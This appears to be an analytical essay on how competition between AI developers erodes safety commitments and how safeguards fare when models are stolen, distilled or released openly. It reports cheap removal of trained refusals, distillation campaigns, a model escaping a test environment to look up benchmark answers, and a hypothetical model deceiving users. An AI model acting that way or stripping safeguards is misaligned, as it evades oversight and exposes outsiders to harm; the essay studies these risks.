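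After readers asked, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it. Competitors cannot rely much on a promise only to consider pausing. But the policy also requires regular public reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, with outside reviews of some of those reports. In a stag hunt, such evidence could make it easier for a rival to be careful.

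OpenAI approached the problem from the other direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which it updated in April 2025, starts with a standard that applies whatever rivals do, then allows an exception. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

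- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after it appeared. The framework presents the last condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but the careless rival's safeguards set the minimum. If that rival releases an open-weight model with no meaningful safeguards, as Fasano and colleagues say Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, almost any safeguard is more protective. The condition about overall risk would still apply, but it gets easier to meet as dangerous models spread, because each further release adds less to the existing danger. Two companies could each relax their rules on these grounds by correctly citing the other.

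OpenAI's internal safety group must also consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions do not apply to this more routine judgment.

The two policies lead to different behavior in the same situation:

| Situation | Anthropic, for highly capable models | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delays until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Keeps its usual requirements |
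| All close rivals are careful | Matches or exceeds their precautions, delaying if necessary | Keeps its usual requirements |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Promises no delay, but may choose one | May lower its requirements, under three conditions |

Google DeepMind has a similar system of capability thresholds. Its September 2025 update describes adding protections before a model reaches a threshold and explicitly deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The news outlet Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the head of Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

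### How far rivalry explains the changes

The best evidence that competition weakened a safety promise is Anthropic's own explanation. The February policy says the change was "driven by a collective action problem", in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others went ahead. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy says the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", so the company was responding to what it expected its rivals to do rather than to a rival that had already pulled ahead.

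A company's account of its own motives is useful but not neutral, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise was too hard to keep. There are signs that this promise was getting harder to keep. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic also says that fixed lists of protections had proved too rigid. Competition may still have played a part, since a company with no competitors could have waited until it knew how to keep its promise. But these other reasons make it difficult to say how much of the change competition accounts for.

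The change also coincided with a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and calling the company a supply chain risk. The article does not show that the dispute led Anthropic to revise its policy.

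The dispute shows directly how a rival can weaken the effect of a refusal. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say the agreement leaves a lot of room for military use. Anthropic lost by refusing, but at least some customers seem to have rewarded it, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the next few days.

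Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, told Axios that AI companies had spent years holding back broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, competition still explains the companies' weaker promises, but they are partly responsible for how intense it is.

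The evidence on testing time is thinner. In April 2025, The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that month in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence". It said experts would continue to carry out deeper studies. Under the framework, every covered model goes through the automated tests, but a deeper study happens only if the safety group wants more evidence.

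Rivalry probably contributes to that faster cadence, but so do better training methods. A shorter review is not always less careful, since an automated test may find in an hour what used to take a team a week. More frequent tests are not always better either. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also disclosed that it had missed the old deadline by three days. To find out whether competition makes testing worse, researchers would have to check whether pre-release tests cover and catch less when the nearest rival is closer.

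## How a careful developer's system reaches a less careful one

A company's safety policy covers only the models it controls. A less careful developer can obtain a careful company's work through theft, distillation, leaked or published ideas, or an open release, and these routes leave the copier with different amounts of work to do:

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs | Main delay |
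|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Chips to run it | Breaking in |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | A good model of its own, and chips to improve it | Collecting answers and training on them |
| Ideas and staff | The ability to build similar models | Chips, data and engineers for full training | The training itself |
| Open release | The whole model | Chips to run it | The download |

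### Stealing the weights

Training is the expensive part of making a model, and someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also has to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but many employees know it, and someone who has the weights may be able to infer it.

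RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, tampered equipment and an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A company has to defend all these routes at once, because good protection against hackers won't stop a bribed employee.

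The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight. Level 4 also includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at only one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

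RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. One difficulty is that a model must be online to serve customers. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

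Strong security also slows a company down. Level 4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to skimp on security, as it does with other precautions. It also has a selfish reason to prevent theft, which, unlike many other safety failures, directly helps its rivals. But that reason covers only the company's own losses, not the harm strangers might do with the stolen copy.

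### Training on the model's answers

A copier can distill a stronger model by using it as a customer would, without breaking in. The copier asks the model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model set exercises for the weaker one or grade its attempts.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one small project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

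Commercial campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

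The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would help train another model to reason. The copying can also start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

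Distillation on the scale of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges can cheaply improve a model that the copier has already trained, but it yields far too few tokens to build one from scratch. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million tokens. Both figures are invented, but at those values the exchanges would have cost $390,000, about half a percent of the cost of training GPT-4. They would have yielded 26 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 500 times as many.

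NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The three American security agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They also wrote that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Z.ai made GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, but taking data from GPT-5.5 would not prove that those abilities came from that data.

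Some of the dates in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model R1. The two American models came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended. These errors are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but they don't refute the wider accusation, which Anthropic's own records partly support.

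Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They are right that the technique is standard. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful. It is not illegal in itself. The dispute is mainly about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

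It is less clear how much of China's progress is due to distillation. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but those are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped.

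Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, attributes Chinese developers' progress to several causes. In *2028* (2026), the company cites their talent, their ways around American limits on chip sales, and distillation. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor, and that distillation helped make up for a shortage of compute.

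A clean test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the developers could do that. On the present evidence, distillation probably explains more about how quickly Chinese companies match particular skills, such as coding, than about their ability to train large models.

American companies can make distillation harder by subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers, as the agencies recommend, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying also gets worse answers. Withholding a model altogether protects it better, but the company then loses sales. A company under competitive pressure will therefore tend to sell access to its best models, which gives buyers a chance to copy them.

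### Ideas and the people who carry them

A rival can also learn how a company built its model, then build its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers this kind of know-how, which includes model designs, training methods and ways of getting more out of a finished model. It cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much compute to match the leader, unless it learns the leader's methods.

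A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, but an important idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They thought attackers at every level, including amateurs, could easily exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk. Rivals can also learn of some ideas from a public release, with little need for a leak. After OpenAI released o1, every rival knew that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth trying.

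A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they go out of date as better models appear. Stealing a method doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers published in 2017. A rival that had learned of it earlier could have used it to improve all its later language models. The method came partly out of safety research, so publishing safety work can also help less careful developers build more capable products.

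Employees who change jobs take with them ideas and a sense, hard to write down, of which experiments are worth running. The main defense against leaks is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for ideas, parallel to those for weights, and suggest that most frontier developers may already take the measures at the lower levels. The top two levels could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, perhaps with government help. Such secrecy could keep a company's own safety staff from seeing enough of a system to judge its dangers.

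Suspicion can also drive away the people whose knowledge matters most. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

The best documented precedent is the first Soviet atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Two spies had each supplied the design, which reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the American project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

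The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. The United States also published an official account of its bomb project five days after bombing Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

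The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design is a fairly good guide to the theft of ideas in AI. The Soviet Union already had excellent physicists and still had to produce the plutonium, just as a developer with a stolen training method still needs engineers and chips. The stolen design also weakened the Western allies' control of the world's high-quality uranium ore, because it used plutonium, which the Soviets could make from the poorer ore they had. A stolen idea that reduces the compute needed for training would similarly weaken limits on chips.

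The history is a poor guide to the theft of weights, because weights are a finished product. A thief can test them within hours and run as many copies as its chips allow. The time saved depends on the thief. A developer three months behind the best public models can save only about three months by stealing one of them, or perhaps six by stealing an unreleased model. A criminal group that could never have trained a frontier model would gain far more.

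Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction, and they risked long prison sentences or execution. But an employee who sells a private company's secrets may face a much lighter punishment, so money could tempt more people.

### Why one release is enough

RAND points out that guarding any particular copy of a model's weights has no value once a company has released them. If several developers can build the same dangerous model, keeping it from the public requires all of them to withhold it.

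Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its model as safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. To keep the total risk at 10% with five developers, each could be wrong only about 2% of the time.

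Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises even if everyone means well, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for all of them. They suggested that people in this position give more weight to the rest of the group's views. If the five developers released a model only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. Giving each developer a veto would prevent even more mistaken releases, but it would also block many safe ones. If each developer wrongly feared a safe model 10% of the time, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

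Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their mistakes are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake together, the risk would stay at 10%. But competition raises the risk, because a developer that hopes to win users with a release has a motive to believe it is safe. Having more developers also raises the risk of theft. If five developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to rob only one, and will probably choose the one with the weakest security.

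### The case for releasing weights

One argument for open release is that it allows outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model's inner workings, retrain it and publish what they find, without permission from a company that may dislike the results. Secrecy can hide dangers even from the people it is supposed to protect. Secrecy may be part of the reason the United States failed to seriously study the catastrophic risks of thermonuclear war while it was building a large arsenal early in the Cold War.

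Open release can also keep power from becoming too concentrated. If a few companies control all the strongest models, they or their governments decide who may use those models and on what terms. An open-weight model gives everyone else an alternative that nobody can take away. American companies, like Chinese ones, also benefit from others' work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

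Researchers can scrutinize a model without a public release if the company gives them deep access, but the company then chooses its own critics. The argument about power does depend on release, and it becomes harder to accept as models become more dangerous, because a model that lets a small country stop depending on an American company also lets a criminal group avoid that company's rules.

The harm that releasing a model adds depends on what attackers can already get and how well defenders have prepared. The case for release is strong if the model is no more dangerous than those already available. If it has new hacking abilities, a delay gives defenders time to repair their software, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company can release a model later but cannot take back a release, so it has good reason to wait if it is unsure. That reason weakens if the company expects a rival to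 release a similar model anyway.

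## Which safety features survive copying

Suppose that developer A finishes training a powerful model in January and sets aside six months to test it and build safeguards. Developer B steals the weights in February, drops whatever safeguards it can, and puts the model to use in March. A releases its own version in July, as planned. The dates are invented, but they show whom A's caution slows down:

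| What A does | A's release | B's release |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes training in January and tests for six months | July | March |
| Finishes training in January and tests for a year | The following January | March |
| Finishes training in January and releases at once | January | March |
| Finishes training in April and tests for six months | October | June |

B's release comes two months after A finishes training, however long A spends on tests. Longer testing therefore delays only A's release, but each month A saves in training brings B's release forward by a month. Under A's original plan, the only version in use from March to July is the one without safeguards.

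A's tests still have some value. If A discovers in April that the model can break into a common type of server, A can warn the people who run those servers, though it cannot repair B's copy. To delay B, A would have to guard the weights better or pause before it finishes training rather than after.

The result also depends on how B gets its copy. If B can only distill the model, it has to wait until A sells access in July. If the copying then takes three months, B releases in October, and A's six months of testing have delayed both releases. The public is still exposed to B's version for as long as anyone uses it, so it matters which of A's safeguards that version keeps.

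### What stays behind and what travels

Safeguards fall into four groups, which copying affects differently:

| Safeguard | Example | If B copies the weights | If B distills the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls around the model | Monitoring, filters, user checks, staged access | They stay with A | They stay with A, but can limit what B collects |
| Trained refusals | Declining to help with a cyberattack | They travel, but B can remove them | They often fail to carry over |
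| Missing knowledge | No training on dangerous biology | It stays missing until someone adds it | B's own model may already have it |
| Goals and character | Honesty, accepting correction | They travel, and may be hard to remove | Uncertain |

Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users depend on control over access to the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes. Repairing a safeguard when someone finds a way past it also depends on that control.

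Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how much of a safety plan can depend on controls outside the model. At the launch in August 2026, the company described systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and training that taught it to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. When Z.ai published the weights, only the effects of the training went with them, so someone running a downloaded copy could leave out the other safeguards.

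### How cheaply refusals come off

A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training. Developers usually then use much less training to teach it to refuse harmful requests, which seems to change the model only slightly and leave its abilities intact. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and keep the abilities.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes a test in which Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals. The work took about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. The model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the test. Afterward it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same work for about $1,200. Within days of the model's release, other people had put altered versions online.

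A separate group, with researchers from Brown University, Imperial College London and an Anthropic fellowship program, got a similar result with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a newsletter's summary of their evaluation, one tester reduced the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its main capabilities. By comparison, training a frontier model can cost tens of millions of dollars.

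A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test by the research organization FAR.AI, found that Moonshot's newer model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

Some Chinese open-weight models rarely refused harmful requests in the first place, so they had few safeguards to remove. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of them since January 2025. Just Security, a site on national security law and policy, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

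Later models did better on such requests, but only when the bad intent was obvious. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a publicly known trick to get around its refusals. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working attacks on a browser component and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave similar help with attacks in a joint British and American test that month (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

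Whether a model should refuse those tasks is not obvious, because security researchers also build attacks to prove that a flaw is real, and there is often no way to identify the user from the request. A closed developer can check users' identities and monitor their activity over time, but a copy of the model lacks those controls. CAISI adds that its results are a lower bound on misuse, since it tested only prompting and did not alter any weights.

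### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take something closer to full retraining. Most attempts have failed. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose a dangerous skill or knowledge, but it often hides the knowledge instead of erasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in prompts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that other leading defenses are still vulnerable to simple variations of known attacks.

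The defenses are also hard to compare. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. As of August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have gone through reported tests of hostile retraining before release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that OpenAI reported even the retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Such a test is more useful than a count of refusals because it measures what a copier could get out of the model after removing the refusals.

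### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data instead of training the model not to reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary text and some on text with certain biology filtered out. They tested the models with harmless questions about related biology as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

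The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version discarded all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

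The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defenses had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text quickly defeated the rival defense tested, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, because there was little hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

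The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, that would cost around $70. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A company or state that had stolen a valuable model could afford to try for much longer, so these results are more reassuring about amateurs than about rival developers.

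A filtered model can also use knowledge that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues provided a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. This is less dangerous if the user has to find the passage first, since they could read it without the model's help. A second defense, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, made models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

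For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. The developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and give trusted users access to it through a separate database. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

A later study suggests that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training text, instead of whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, needed about 7,000 times as much compute to become as good at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text. For that model, filtering also withstood hostile retraining ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Both models were far smaller than the frontier models a rival would want to copy.

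Moonshot provides a test at a much larger scale. It says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
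| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The effect was small, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A developer can remove texts about dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but removing the ability to find flaws in code is much harder. Filtering is therefore a more promising defense against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, and a poor defense against any danger that comes from general intelligence.

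### Goals and character

Developers also try to give a model lasting dispositions, such as honesty or a willingness to let people correct it. Copies of the weights keep these dispositions, at least until someone tries to change them. Political training is one example. CAISI runs downloaded Chinese models on its own servers, and Just Security says CAISI's reports found "deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party". This alignment can vary by language. In Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, CAISI found strong political censorship in Chinese answers but only weak censorship in English ones.

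Nobody knows how well a good character would survive a determined attempt to remove it. If developers add it late in training, it may be as easy to remove as refusals are. It might last longer if they taught it in the first stage of training, the approach in *Alignment Pretraining*. The resistance of filtered models only partly supports that hope, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge to restore it but may need only examples of different behavior, which are easy to write, to change a model's character.

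Copying preserves a model's character even when that character is bad. Suppose A's tests reveal in May that the model deceives its users when it expects to get away with it. A can then retrain the model before the July release. But B, which did not get A's test results with the weights, has been using the deceptive version since March and may not know there is anything to fix.

### What distillation carries over

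In distillation, the copier trains a model, called the student, to imitate the original model's answers. The student has its own weights and may already have some safeguards. If the copier asks the original model only about programming, the student has no examples of refusals to imitate.

The student can even become less safe than it was before. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a general model trained on a medical model's answers. Given 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 43, the medical model, itself a poor example, to 33, and the original general model to 23. The increase from 23 to 43 is large, even though the original model looked safer than it was, because it refused only about a fifth of the prompts and many of its other answers were apparently harmless.

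Other experiments also found that distillation can weaken safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made student models more useful but weakened their existing refusals. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained to imitate a teacher's safe refusals still became less safe. Refusals in the training data are examples of the teacher's responses to particular requests, and they don't include the process that produced those responses.

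Copying can still preserve safety behavior. The method in *SafeSteer* (2026) passed on a teacher model's safety behavior without its habit of refusing nearly every harmless request. But this required deliberately training the copy for safety, whereas the models in the other studies lost safety without anyone trying to remove it.

A teacher model's traits can also reach a student through data that seems unrelated to them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on this discovery. In the original experiments, the transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model. A rival developer's model normally has a different base, so a careful company cannot count on its model's character reaching a copy this way.

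Safety controls that aren't copied, such as filters, may still affect a distilled model by limiting the data the copier can collect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks in the joint British and American test. The best models did so in 20 on average. If Moonshot had distilled Claude, Claude's filters could have kept the relevant answers out of its data.

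That explanation is plausible but unproven, and any such protection was brief. Kimi K3 came out in July, and by October Kimi K3.1 Pro was solving more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's own test, even after the cuts. A filter can keep examples of a skill from a copier, but the copier can teach its model the skill in other ways. Axios reports, for instance, that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice.

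### Lag, computing power and the copier's own fears

The example of A and B may be too pessimistic, because copies usually lag behind the original. AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, and CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall. If B cannot start until A's release in July and then needs five months, its copy arrives in December. Defenders who hear of the danger in January then have 11 months to prepare, six of which come from A's testing.

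The lag gives people time but does not restore any safeguards. It also seems to be shrinking, since AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. Cheaper training would probably shorten it further for developers that distill or rebuild a model. It would make little difference to a thief, who already avoids most of the lag.

Another objection is that stolen or downloaded weights are useless without chips. GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, and a rival would need a great deal of it to serve millions of customers or automate its own research. Limits on chips can therefore hold back a company or state with either aim.

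Compute costs are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to carry out only a few attacks. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 117 attempts at the highest price and about 8,400 at the lowest. Vonk describes an Anthropic test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known browser flaw into a working attack for $20.40. The need for compute is the objection to the example that weakens most as models get cheaper to run.

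A copier may also keep safeguards to protect itself. A company that fears losing control of its AI has a reason to monitor it, whether it trained the model or stole it. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, the sort of behavior that would worry its owner. Chinese developers have shown some caution in public. Moonshot filtered its data, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that, to the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

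B's fear of losing control of its copy only partly protects outsiders. It gives B a reason to watch the copy and limit what it can do inside B's own systems, but much less reason to stop customers from using the model to harm outsiders. B may also misjudge the danger, particularly if it took the model before A finished testing.

Lower prices let more people run a copy of a model, and only one of them has to remove the safeguards and pass the result on. This holds even though lower prices do not make any individual copier less afraid, and more capable models may make copiers more afraid.

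## What rivals know and believe about one another

How careful a developer is depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are, and it often has to guess. Better information could lead it to take more risks. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the fewest risks when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own.

### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

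In that model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and can raise its score by giving up safety. A real developer probably knows its own capability but not its rivals', so the model also covers that case. These are the chances of disaster with two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
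| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities both take every precaution. Each expects to win half the time, and cutting safety would improve its chances too little to justify the added risk. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety because it will probably lose anyway, while a team that learns it is strong is more careful, to protect its likely win. At full enmity, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so the stronger team wins. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

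If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A quarter of the time the lead is more than 1, and the leader takes every precaution. The rest of the time the risk averages 56%, so the overall risk is 42%.

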